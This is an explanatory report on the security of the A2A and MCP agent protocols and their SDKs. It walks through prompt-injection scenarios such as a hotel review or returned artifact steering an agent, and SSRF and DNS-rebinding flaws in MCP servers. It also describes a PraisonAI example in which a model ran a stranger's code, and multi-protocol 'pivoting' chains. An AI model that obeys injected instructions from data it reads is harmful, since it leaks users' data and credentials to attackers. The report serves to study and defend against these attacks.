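# Security of the APIs and SDKs that connect AI agents

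## How AI agents connect, and where an attacker can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The industry has no standard definition, but Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025) gives a similar one. Since 2025, companies have begun to connect their agents so that one firm's agent can hand part of a job to another's. An outsider or a dishonest partner may use any of these connections to reach data, credentials or tools that belong to someone else.

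An application programming interface (API) is a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from others, in a fixed form. A hotel chain's API might accept a date and return a list of available rooms. Instead of writing the code for these exchanges by hand, most developers use a software development kit (SDK), a library that builds the requests, reads the replies and handles errors. Microsoft (2026) tells developers that they can open an existing agent to other agents with "a few lines of hosting code". This creates a security risk, because developers who add those lines also adopt every decision the library's developers made about what to check and what to let through, usually without having read the code.

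### A2A and MCP

A protocol is a set of rules that lets the programs following it exchange requests with one another. The two that matter most for agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 to connect agents to other agents.

One argument for MCP is that it reduces the number of connectors developers need to build. Without a shared standard, ten AI applications and twenty tools could need 200 separate connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 30 implementations. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, describes MCP as the vertical link between an agent and its tools, and A2A as the horizontal link between peer agents.

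A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for connecting to tools and A2A for connecting to other agents, because the two behave differently. A tool takes structured input and returns a fairly predictable result, often in a single exchange, while an agent plans, asks the caller questions and may work for hours.

The distinction is less firm than the advice suggests. The same document allows for a remote agent that offers some of its skills through MCP. The caller then requests what looks like a tool, but a language model at the other end does the work. Lotfi and colleagues contrast the two protocols by trust, describing MCP servers as subordinate to the program that uses them and A2A agents as independent, with hidden internal state. That contrast fits a tool running on the user's own machine. It fits much less well when another company operates the MCP server and has put an agent behind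 it, because the caller sees about as little as it would in A2A.

Both protocols have quickly changed in ownership and form. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August. Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable specification, was frozen on March 12, 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, which still treated it as current in late August. On August 17, 2026, A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation. The move put A2A in the same foundation as MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

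MCP's latest revision is named for its release date, July 28, 2026. The Model Context Protocol blog's list of posts shows that by August the maintainers had published a roadmap for future releases but no newer revision. The main change is that the core protocol no longer keeps state. Servers previously had to store each client's session, but now each request is self-contained, so any of a company's servers can answer it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate also describes an extension for long-running work, which makes it easier to put an agent behind an MCP server, and an authorization scheme closer to common practice. A2A still stores tasks and conversations, which are valuable to an attacker.

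Adoption is harder to judge than announcements suggest. In *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organizations supporting A2A by April 2026. Supporting the protocol doesn't necessarily mean using it, and Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only five of 22 AI firms using it in November. Some deployments are still large. Huawei uses A2A to connect Celia, the assistant in its operating system, to the agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). MCP is far more widespread. In their July release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main SDKs, though this figure overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same library repeatedly.

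### One booking, three companies

Suppose a traveller asks an AI travel agent for a flight to New York. The company behind the travel agent doesn't sell tickets, so its agent delegates the booking to a second company's booking agent. The booking agent calls a third company's payment agent to charge the traveller.

In A2A, the agent that delegates a task is the client agent, and the agent that receives it is the remote agent. The booking agent is an intermediary because it is a remote agent to the travel agent and a client agent to the payment agent.

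The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the rules for all this. It shows how binding each rule is with keywords common in internet standards: MUST marks an obligation, SHOULD a strong recommendation, and MAY an option. Lotfi and colleagues divide an exchange under these rules into six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption, and termination.

In discovery, the travel agent obtains the booking agent's agent card. This is a file, normally at a fixed path on the operator's web domain, that lists the agent's name, network addresses, skills and accepted forms of authentication. A client can also find cards through a registry, or its developer can configure them in advance. Everything on the card is the operator's own description of its agent. An optional cryptographic signature from the operator lets a reader detect tampering and tie the card to the holder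 of a particular key. Other agents read the skills section when they choose where to send work, which is why Ghumare calls the examples in it "closer to product copy than to documentation".

In the second stage, authentication, each agent proves its identity. (Authorization is the separate decision about what that agent may do.) The booking agent presents the same kind of certificate as a secure website. The travel agent uses one of the methods listed on the card. One common method is OAuth, a standard that lets a program obtain a token for limited access to a service without revealing the user's password. This is usually a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use, including someone who stole it. Another method is mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption behind secure websites, and ordinarily only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that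 it holds the matching private key.

The travel agent obtains its credentials outside A2A and attaches them to every request, and the booking agent must check them every time. That check identifies only the agent at the other end of this one connection. When the booking agent later calls the payment agent, it authenticates again, as itself. In this arrangement, which Lotfi and colleagues call hop-by-hop, each agent authenticates to its immediate neighbour, and the protocol does not carry the traveller's identity from one end of the chain to the other. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, report the same limitation in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, after moving parts of their own assistant onto A2A, though they say they would choose the protocol again.

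Initiation begins when the travel agent sends a message asking for the flight. The booking agent could answer a simple question directly with another message. A booking takes longer, so the booking agent creates a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier, current state and history. The task belongs to a context, the stored conversation that several tasks can share. If the traveller later wants a hotel as well, the travel agent can send a new request with the same context identifier. The booking agent can then use that identifier to look up the earlier conversation, including everything the traveller has told it so far, and give it to its language model instead of asking for the dates again.

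During execution, the travel agent can check the task's state periodically, hold a connection open to receive updates as they come, or register a webhook, a web address where the booking agent sends notifications. Meanwhile, the booking agent might search an airline's inventory through MCP. It also opens a second A2A exchange, with the payment agent, that uses a different Agent Card, different credentials and a different task.

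The travel agent sees none of that. A2A's designers call this opaque execution. Agents cooperate using declared skills and exchanged information, without access to each other's plans, memory or tools. Ghumare writes that the client gets "a card, a task ID, and the states it passes through". Opacity lets competitors work together without revealing how their products operate. Lotfi and colleagues point out that it also leaves the client no way to verify what the remote agent did with the data.

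The fifth stage, interruption, may never happen or may happen several times. If the traveller forgot to mention a departure city, the booking agent marks the task as needing input and asks for the city. The travel agent replies with another message under the same task identifier.

A separate state covers missing authorization. If the payment agent needs the traveller's approval before it charges anything, it pauses its task. The booking agent cannot give that approval, so it may pause its own task too, and the request passes up the chain until it reaches the traveller. The A2A Protocol specification recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, over a separate secure channel. Developers may choose to pass it back down the chain instead, but then every agent on the way handles it. In that case, the specification recommends encrypting the credential and binding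 it to the agent that requested it, so that the agents in between cannot read or use it.

The task ends in one of four states: completed, failed, canceled or rejected. If it completed successfully, the booking agent returns the ticket as an artifact, A2A's term for a finished output such as a document or an image. The task accepts no more messages after it ends, but the booking agent's operator can keep the context for as long as it chooses.

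| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | The traveller's request; the booking agent's card, messages, task states and artifact | The booking agent's model, instructions and tools; whether a payment agent took part, unless the booking agent mentions it |
| Booking agent | The travel agent's credentials and messages; the payment agent's card, messages and task states | What the traveller actually typed, unless the travel agent passes it on; the internals of either neighbour |
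| Payment agent | The booking agent's credentials and its request for a charge | The travel agent; the traveller's wishes, except as the booking agent relays them |

The payment agent has the least information but the most direct access to money. If the booking agent requests $900 when the traveller agreed to $600, the request still comes from an authenticated client and in the correct form. The basic exchange gives the payment agent no way to compare the two amounts.

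### Where an attacker can stand

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent follows as an instruction, even though it comes from someone without authority to instruct the agent. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the data it processes as text.

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The idea is much older than language models, but Semgrep calls these models the problem "personified" and expects a revival of systems that grant a program access to one specific resource at a time. In such a system, it matters much less what someone persuades the program to request.

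Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to an address the attacker chose, often inside a private network the attacker cannot reach directly. Webhooks are an obvious opening because the client supplies the address to which the remote agent sends data. Under the specification, the remote agent should reject private and local addresses and, where appropriate, keep a list of permitted ones.

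An attacker's options depend on their position in the system, and the easiest position to reach is the client's. Semgrep notes that agent cards make endpoints simple to find, and a public booking service is open to new customers, so a criminal may be able to register like anyone else. A malicious client can send hostile text to the booking agent's model, supply a dangerous webhook address, or submit the ID of another customer's task or context. The specification requires the server to check that the caller is authorized for every operation, but it is up to each server's developers to implement that check.

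An attacker can instead operate the remote agent and wait for work. The attacker writes a card describing an attractive booking service, and travel agents send it names, dates and perhaps passport numbers. The attacker keeps the data and chooses what to send back. The returned artifact might be a forged ticket, and it might also contain an injected instruction, which the travel agent's model will read while it has access to the traveller's mailbox and calendar.

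An intermediary can attack the agents on both sides of it. A dishonest booking agent receives the traveller's details from one side and the payment agent's answers from the other, and it can alter, withhold or keep anything that passes through. Neither side sees the other's exchange with the booking agent, so neither can notice a discrepancy alone.

Lotfi and colleagues consider exactly these positions of client, server and intermediary. They assume the attacker has authenticated properly and follows every rule in the specification, including the optional safeguards. This assumption is useful because it separates gaps in the specification from mistakes in software, but it excludes attackers who never take part in the protocol.

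One of these is someone who writes text an agent reads, such as a hotel review, which anyone can post. If the booking agent reads a review containing an injected instruction, the instruction may steer that agent or pass to the travel agent inside an artifact. In the second case, the travel agent receives it over an encrypted connection from a partner with valid credentials. Authentication correctly identifies the booking agent but doesn't establish who wrote the instruction. This attacker needs no account, card or knowledge of A2A, and can turn an honest company's agent into a hostile client or remote agent without the company noticing.

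The other is the publisher of a library. An SDK runs inside the agent's own process and can generally read whatever the agent can read, including its credentials. Someone who slips malicious code into an update, or publishes a convincing imitation under a similar name, can therefore attack the agent without sending it a message. An honest publisher can also introduce a flaw by mistake, but it does no harm until a client or remote agent exploits it. Either problem can spread widely, because thousands of agents may share the same few libraries. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* guide lists six official SDKs for A2A, in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, C# and Rust, and they do not all adopt a new version of the protocol at the same time.

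People who study these attacks locate the fault in different places, so they favor different remedies. Some blame the code. In their view, a server that fetches a forbidden address, or shows one customer another's task, has an ordinary bug that its developers should find and patch as they would in any web service. Others blame the protocols, because software can follow every rule and still be open to attack if the rules omit a protection, such as proof that a card's claims are true. Patching a single SDK can't supply that protection. A third group blames the trust between agents. They argue that a language model that treats a peer's text as reliable, or as an order, will act on a hostile message even when the code has no bugs and the protocol has delivered the message as designed.

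## The view that these are ordinary software flaws

People who hold this view accept that a language model gives attackers a new way to deliver bad input, but argue that the damage still happens in conventional code, where developers can prevent it with existing methods.

In *Otto Support*, the security-testing firm Bishop Fox describes server-side request forgery (SSRF) and token passthrough (forwarding a caller's credential to another service) as "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". The firm recommends equally old remedies: checking where each request is going, dividing the network so that one server can't reach everything, and, for token passthrough, "mostly just not doing it".

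Public records of software flaws fit this view. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a catalogue that covers all kinds of software, links 6,723 recorded vulnerabilities to SSRF. Agent libraries also have other types of flaws that are at least as old. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6167* (2025) describes a path traversal in python-a2a, an independent A2A library. In a path traversal, the caller supplies a file path that leads outside the folder the program is supposed to expose. Version 0.5.6 of python-a2a fixed the flaw.

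Divya (2026) reported in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* that researchers had verified 253 vulnerabilities across 118 MCP servers, an average of about two per server. This count doesn't show whether fixing the flaws one at a time will be enough.

### How request forgery works

Suppose the booking company gives its agent an MCP tool that downloads hotel web pages. The agent passes the tool a web address, and the MCP server behind the tool fetches the page and returns its text. One hotel's page contains an injected instruction to fetch a second address, supposedly for the latest room rates. The agent calls the tool again with the second address, which belongs to a machine inside the booking company's network.

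The attacker could not have reached that machine directly, because a firewall blocks outsiders. The MCP server sits behind the firewall, so its request goes through. The agent receives whatever the machine returns, perhaps a page from a staff system, as an ordinary tool result. The attacker then needs only a way to get the text out, such as a further instruction to include it in a reply. An attacker who is already a client of the booking agent can skip the hotel page and ask the agent to fetch the address.

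One of the most valuable targets on a rented cloud machine is the metadata service, an internal address where a program can look up facts about the machine it runs on. In some configurations, the service also provides temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. An attacker who obtains those credentials may be able to use the account without going through the agent.

The address can also arrive in a field not meant for addresses, such as a header (one of the labelled lines that accompany a web request). Pluto Security examined mcp-atlassian, a popular unofficial MCP server that connects AI assistants to the workplace products Jira and Confluence, and found that a header influenced where the server sent its own requests.

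A malicious server can also attack its clients. *MCP Security Research* describes a server that refuses a request and gives the client an address where it can supposedly learn how to log in. The Python and TypeScript MCP SDKs fetched that address without checking where it led, so the request came from the client's machine, inside the client's network.

### Five organizations with the same flaw

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, has supplied much of the recent evidence. Five organizations fixed SSRF in their MCP servers after he reported it, according to Stanciuc's *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026).

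Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which gives agents access to databases and, through a general-purpose component, to other web services. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes it to the part of the toolbox that sends web requests. The toolbox cleaned up the text that callers supplied, but it then followed any redirect (a reply that sends the client to a different address) without checking the destination's IP address. A caller could therefore start from a permitted site and reach a private address.

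Google rated the severity at 8.0 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists 35 affected releases, from 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google had already tightened the same component in May. The release notes in *github googleapis/mcp-toolbox v1.3.0* (2026) include a fix that stops callers from escaping the path the developer had configured, but it left redirects open. IONIX's *CVE-2026-14540* dates the fuller fix, version 1.5.0, to June 18. That version lets operators allow or block ranges of addresses and guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a different address after the check.

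JPMorgan Chase's case was simpler. Its open-source server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content, but only one checked the website against an approved list. The other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that did not fetch addresses supplied by callers, so JPMorgan introduced the flaw when it added that feature. According to Mohiuddin, the flaw was of medium severity, and the bank confirmed it and deployed a fix.

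Weaviate, a database company, restricted the addresses in its Google module to Google's own API hosts. DINUM, the French government's digital directorate, had a server for the national open-data platform that fetched addresses supplied along with the data. DINUM fixed this flaw, as did the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia.

Five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings in early October. An open finding is a report the owner has not yet resolved, and it doesn't mean anyone has broken in. The evidence for the five completed fixes is also uneven. Google's advisory credits Mohiuddin and describes the flaw in detail, but much of what Stanciuc reports about the others comes from Mohiuddin's own write-up.

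### The complete address check

The standard defense against SSRF has five steps:

1. Parse the address into its parts, and accept only ordinary web addresses.
2. Resolve the hostname, which means looking up its numeric IP address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names.
3. Refuse the request if the IP address is private, local or otherwise reserved. This includes the cloud metadata service.
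4. Connect to the IP address that passed the check, without looking up the name again.
5. If the reply is a redirect, repeat all of this for the new address or refuse to follow it.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Mohiuddin, writing as Syed, 2026) proposes most of these steps as requirements for MCP servers. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the body that writes internet standards, so its requirements are not binding.

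The steps are simple to describe, but published advisories show developers getting each one wrong, often in code they wrote to prevent SSRF.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* describes a parsing failure in auth-fetch-mcp. The developers correctly blocked the usual forms of the server's local address. But the newer IPv6 format can also contain an older IPv4 address, and Node.js, which the server runs on, converted such addresses into a different notation before the check ran. The check didn't recognize the converted address and let it through.

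The developers of mcp-searxng left out the second step. GitLab's *GHSA-mrvx-jmjw-vggc* (2026) explains that their code checked the text of a hostname against a list of forbidden names but never looked up its address. Anyone who owns a domain can point it at a private address, so an attacker could pass the check with a domain that wasn't on the list. OSV's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) records the same omission in a server for searching open-data portals, where it let attackers bypass an earlier SSRF fix.

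ToolHive, a program for running MCP servers, did check the numeric address against its developers' own list of private ranges. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54450* (2026) reports that the list omitted two ranges that some networks use to translate between IPv6 and IPv4. On those networks, the metadata service had a second address that ToolHive treated as public.

The fourth step is the easiest to miss, because the code can look complete without it. In DNS rebinding, the attacker controls a domain and so can choose the answers to lookups of its name. The first lookup returns a harmless public address, which passes the check. The software that makes the connection then looks up the name again, gets a private address, and connects to it, even though the check was correct about the first address.

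This happened in mcp-atlassian after its developers responded to the original header flaw by adding a check. The check looked up the name once, but the code then passed the name, rather than the address it had checked, to the component that made the request. OffSeq's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* recommends tying the connection to the address that the check approved. The developers of another package, mcpgateway, knew about the gap. A comment in their source code, quoted in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3684*, explains how an attacker could return a public address for the check and a private one for the connection.

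Redirects caused Google's flaw, and they can also make rebinding possible again. The agent framework PraisonAI has a web-crawling tool that can load pages in a full browser. The developers had written a check, but the browser, a separate program, made the connections. According to GCVE, the browser looked up names again and followed redirects with no check on each new connection.

A correct check protects only the requests that pass through it. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-pr64-jmmf-jp54*, ToolHive's developers didn't apply their check to the requests used to find out how to log in to a remote server. Those requests also ran outside the container meant to isolate the server. ToolHive version 0.31.0 fixed the problem. New cases continue to appear. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on December 2, describes a critical flaw in the two functions that checked addresses for mcp-fetch-server.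 Version 1.2.0 fixes it, and OffSeq knew of no attacks.

The complete check also has a limit. It stops requests to private addresses, but not to an attacker's own server, which has a public address. A second flaw in Google's toolbox allowed this kind of attack. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481*, a tool for healthcare records fetched the next page of results from whatever address the caller supplied, and it attached the company's bearer token to every request. An attacker could collect the token by supplying the address of their own public server.

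For a tool with a known purpose, a list of approved destinations is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones. Weaviate's fix works this way. A tool that must read any page on the web can't have such a list, so its operator has to rely on the address check, keep credentials away from the tool, and restrict the server's outgoing traffic at the network level. Mohiuddin's draft recommends this network restriction for every MCP server, because it still works when the application's own check has a flaw.

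### Protections that were off by default

DNS rebinding also works in the other direction, against MCP servers that developers run on their own laptops. A developer visits a malicious website while such a server is running. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's replies, and they tell sites apart partly by name. The attacker changes the DNS answer for the malicious site so that its name points to the laptop. The name hasn't changed, so the browser lets the page send requests to the local MCP server and read the replies. The page can then use the server's tools as if it were the developer's own agent.

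The fix is a short check of the host name included in each web request, which lets a local server refuse any name it doesn't expect. The official MCP Python SDK contained this protection but left it off by default. Version 1.23.0 turns it on automatically for servers created with the SDK's standard helper on a local address, according to GitLab's entry for the flaw, CVE-2025-66416. Developers who built their servers from lower-level parts still have to turn it on themselves. The flaw affected only local servers that accepted web requests without authentication, a setup that MCP's security guidance advises against.

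A default in one library can become a flaw in many products. GCVE's *CWE-350* lists dynoxide, a program that was vulnerable to DNS rebinding because it depended indirectly on rmcp, a Rust library for MCP.

Library maintainers have a reason to leave protections off, which is to avoid breaking existing installations. When Google added a setting to limit which hosts its toolbox would answer to, it allowed all hosts by default for this reason. OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* records that the toolbox printed a warning at startup instead. Google also left an old header in one part of the code that let any website read the toolbox's replies, which undid the protection even for some users who had configured it. Google gave that flaw, described in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-9739*, a severity of 9.4.

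Langflow, a tool for building agents, had the most drastic default. It logged visitors in automatically, so a stranger could get full administrator access with one request. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes an October bulletin from IBM on the flaw, which affected versions 1.0.0 through 1.12.8. Earlier fixes had made the resulting credentials expire sooner but had not stopped strangers from getting them.

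### Flaws in the libraries themselves

Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw that users could exploit through an ordinary chat window. Some chat formats let a user attach a file by giving its address. Pydantic AI's download function fetched the file without checking that the address was public, so a user could make the server fetch an internal page or data from the cloud metadata service. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. The flaw affected only applications that accepted message histories from outside users.

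The fix covers nearly all of the address check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026), the library now accepts only web addresses, looks up the hostname before the request, blocks private ranges and checks up to ten redirects. Developers can permit local addresses, but the metadata service stays blocked. For people who can't upgrade, the advisory offers a temporary filter that looks up each hostname and removes suspicious attachments. However, the old library looks up the hostname again when it downloads the file, so DNS rebinding can still defeat the filter.

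PraisonAI's flaw involved no address at all. The framework came with an example A2A server for developers to copy. As OSV's *PYSEC-2026-478* (2026) explains, the example combined three choices:

- It required no login.
- It accepted connections from any network the machine was on, and not only from the machine itself.
- It gave its agent a calculator built on a Python function that runs any code passed to it.

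A stranger could send the agent a message, the model could pass the stranger's text to the calculator, and the server would run it as code. The researchers confirmed this with a real Gemini model, which created a harmless marker file on the server. They noted that servers with a login were not open to strangers in the same way, and that safer tools would not have run code. They recommended replacing the calculator, limiting the example to local connections, and making the server refuse to start if it is public and has no login. Without a login, the framework also let strangers read and cancel other people's tasks.

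A web developer would recognize each of those choices as a beginner's mistake. Only the middle of the chain is new, where the model connected the attacker to the calculator by following instructions in a message. In a conventional application, the attacker would have needed a form connected directly to the calculator.

The official MCP Python SDK had another problem in September, this time with logins. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious server could steal credentials from a client by redirecting the OAuth exchange the client uses to obtain access.

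Money was at stake in the SDKs for x402, an open standard that lets software pay for an API call within the web request itself, without a person approving each payment. The server replies to the first request with its payment options, and the client signs a payment and sends the request again. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, created the standard and handed it to a foundation whose members include Visa and Mastercard.

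The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents* (2026) reports findings that the security firm V12 published on October 22. The SDKs' default client chose the first payment option listed and set no limit on the amount. A hostile API could therefore respond to a routine request by asking for the agent's full balance of a supported token. It could look up that balance beforehand using the wallet's address, which an earlier small payment could reveal. The flaw endangered only agents that signed payments automatically and whose developers had set no limit of their own.

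The new default caps each payment at $1 and allows only dollar-pegged digital currencies that the SDK recognizes. This would have stopped the attack V12 described, but a cap on each payment doesn't limit total spending, so an agent that makes thousands of calls also needs a budget.

V12 rated two other x402 flaws as critical. In the TypeScript SDK, the code that verifies payments on the Solana blockchain could treat permission to spend tokens later as a transfer, so a merchant could deliver something without being paid. Through the second flaw, an agent that contacted a malicious server could be tricked into signing a message that would log the attacker in to some other site. Neither V12 nor the x402 Foundation has reported any attacks that used these flaws.

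| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Google MCP Toolbox, unchecked redirects | 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 | 1.5.0 |
| MCP Python SDK, rebinding protection off | Before 1.23.0 | 1.23.0 |
| MCP Python SDK, OAuth redirection | Before the fixed releases | 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 |
| Pydantic AI, file downloads | 0.0.26 to 1.55.0 | 1.56.0 |
| PraisonAI, example A2A server | Before 4.6.40 | 4.6.40 |
| x402 SDKs, no spending limit | Before August 18, 2026 | Releases of August 18, 2026 |

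Every flaw in the table has a fix, which is the best evidence for the view that known engineering methods are enough. But users still have to learn that they need to update. The x402 Foundation issued no security advisory, and its release notes didn't describe the changes as security fixes. When The Hacker News checked on October 23, the standard tools that warn developers about vulnerable libraries showed no alerts for the last TypeScript and Python releases before the fixes.

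### Whether the repetition has a structural cause

Mohiuddin draws a different lesson from the same kind of evidence, arguing in May 2026 that the problem was structural. He predicted that, if so, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. Stanciuc reports that once a large technology company, a bank and a national government had done so, Mohiuddin called this "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess".

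His five cases show that the flaw recurs, but not how common it is, because he was looking for it. A case he had no part in may be more persuasive. In late September, the makers of Laravel, a framework for the programming language PHP, announced a fix for SSRF in their own AI SDK. Barnes (2026) reports in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that the SDK's adapters for two chat formats, Vercel and AG-UI, fetched file attachments from addresses that users supplied. Pydantic AI had made the same mistake with the same two formats, and its advisory had been public since February. The two teams worked in different languages, but both supported formats that let an untrusted user supply an address for the server to fetch.

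Mohiuddin's explanation, in a draft paper, is that developers of MCP servers tend to assume an authorized program has vetted the requests their server receives, when a language model composed them, possibly after reading text that anyone could have written. He adds that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements, so each team has to notice the danger and build its own defense.

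Conventional web software has the same history, which is a problem for this argument. Unrelated teams have been making the same SSRF mistake for years, which is how the catalogue reached 6,723 entries. JPMorgan's developers had restricted one tool and left its neighbor open, which suggests an oversight by people who already knew the defense. Mohiuddin himself, in *The security problem nobody is talking about* (2026), compared the state of MCP to web security in 2003 and predicted that the field would mature. If the comparison is right, ordinary fixes could work even if the flaws have a structural cause.

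The two sides disagree most about who should provide the fix. The advisories above suggest that if every team has to build the five-step check alone, many will get it wrong, and some will do so twice. A library that includes a checked download function and uses it by default lets one team's work protect everyone who upgrades. Web developers reduced SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into database queries, in much the same way, by using libraries that keep commands and data separate. Pydantic AI's fix and the MCP Python SDK's new default follow this approach.

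Old flaws may still do more harm in agent software than elsewhere. According to the abstract of the TROOPERS conference talk *Breaking the Control Plane*, MCP servers often hold working credentials for a company's live systems, but the people who install them treat them as developer accessories. Mohiuddin scanned public MCP servers and found that about 15% exposed an administration or debugging page without a login. He gave no sample size, so the figure is only a rough indication.

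More broadly, he claims that attackers can combine protocols, which he calls "protocol pivoting". An agent picks up an injected instruction in something it reads. The agent uses an MCP tool to reach an internal service, then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which accepts the task because it trusts the first. The second agent then deals with an outside company under the first agent's identity. A developer who secures only the MCP server, or only the A2A connection, may miss the path between them.

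In his May preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), Mohiuddin calls this a "new attack class". In his June draft, he more modestly calls it a "lateral-movement pattern", using the established term for an intruder's progress from one system to the next, and acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP. Two months before the preprint, *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) had examined weaknesses at the points where software translates between MCP, A2A and an older agent language.

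That history makes it hard to call the whole category new, although the specific route from a tool call to a delegated task may deserve its own name. The five fixes don't settle the matter either, because they confirm only that MCP servers had SSRF flaws, which are the first part of the chain. Google credited Mohiuddin for a flaw of that kind.

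## The view that the protocols leave out necessary protections

People who blame the protocols worry about attacks that work even when the software follows the specification. In such an attack, the client sends a valid request and the server runs every required check, but one customer still receives another customer's data. By contrast, Google could repair its database toolbox because everyone agreed on how it should have handled a redirect.

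If such attacks exist, reviewing code against the specification won't find them, because the code does what the specification says. Lotfi and colleagues add that every implementation that follows the specification inherits the same gap. A bug in A2A's Python library doesn't affect the Java library, but a missing rule affects all six official libraries and any server a company writes itself.

The argument is strongest for protections that no company can add alone. Suppose the payment agent's developers want proof that the traveller agreed to a $600 fare. They can write code to check such a proof, but they will receive one only if the travel agent creates it, the booking agent forwards it, and all three companies use the same format. Protocols exist to set shared formats, so if A2A doesn't define this one, the payment company can't make up for its absence, however good its engineering.

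### Required, recommended and optional safeguards

The keywords MUST, SHOULD and MAY come from RFC 2119, a 1997 memo by Scott Bradner on writing internet standards. Software that ignores a MUST doesn't conform to the standard, but developers may depart from a SHOULD if they have a good reason and have thought through the consequences.

These levels matter most to the company at the other end of the connection. Under the A2A Protocol specification, a server MUST list only the tasks that the client is allowed to see, so a client can expect this of every conforming server. But signing an agent card is optional. A travel agent that insisted on signatures would have to turn away some booking agents that follow the standard, so its developers might accept unsigned cards to avoid losing business.

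Critics complain that A2A makes some important safeguards optional and omits others. Lotfi and colleagues make both complaints, but their study tests only for omitted safeguards. They assume what they call full compliance, in which everyone follows every rule and also uses optional safeguards such as card signing. Real deployments are probably much less careful, but developer negligence can't explain an attack that works under full compliance.

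### How A2ABREAK looks for a missing rule

The study, which researchers at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas published in September 2026, covers version 1.0 of A2A. Their method, A2ABREAK, begins by turning the specification's English into a state machine, a map of the states an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For example, a booking task in the "working" state moves to "input required" when the booking agent asks for a departure city, and returns to "working" when the answer arrives. Some transitions have a condition, such as that the client has authenticated. The state machine makes it easier to spot a transition that should have a condition but doesn't.

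A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, extracts the rules. It reads the specification once for definitions and once for sentences containing a keyword such as MUST, because it tends to confuse the two in a single reading. It then checks each rule against the original text. This produced 929 statements, most of which describe data, such as which fields a message must contain. Only 283 describe a change of state.

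A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, used those 283 to build a state machine for each of the six stages of an exchange, then connected the six machines. After removing duplicates, the researchers had one machine with 37 states and 76 transitions. People reviewed the output at several points so that an early error wouldn't spread.

Opus then searched the machine for weak points, including sensitive transitions with no authorization check and states that a client could reach without an expected earlier step. A vulnerability had to include a possible route through the machine, a security goal in the specification that the route violates, and a missing protection that would have prevented the violation. Each candidate was then challenged in a further pass, by following its route under full compliance with the specification and searching the whole specification for a rule that blocks it.

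One complete run cost $40.97, so A2A's maintainers could afford to repeat it for every new draft. Lotfi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier project on cellular networks, in which experts spent about 2,800 hours annotating specifications by hand.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Over five runs, the search produced 17 different candidates, and the automated check rejected one. Three authors then reviewed the remaining 16 by hand and confirmed 11. They found that one of the other five was a duplicate and that existing rules already prevented the other four.

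Precision is the share of reported findings that are genuine. Leaving out the duplicate, it was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, which is the share of all genuine flaws that a method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The paper doesn't state the recall, but a precision of 73.3% gives an F1 of 84.6% only if recall is 100%. This apparently means that the automated check didn't discard any candidate that the reviewers would have kept. It can't mean that A2ABREAK found every design flaw in A2A, because the figure doesn't cover flaws that the search never proposed, and nobody has an independent list to compare the results with.

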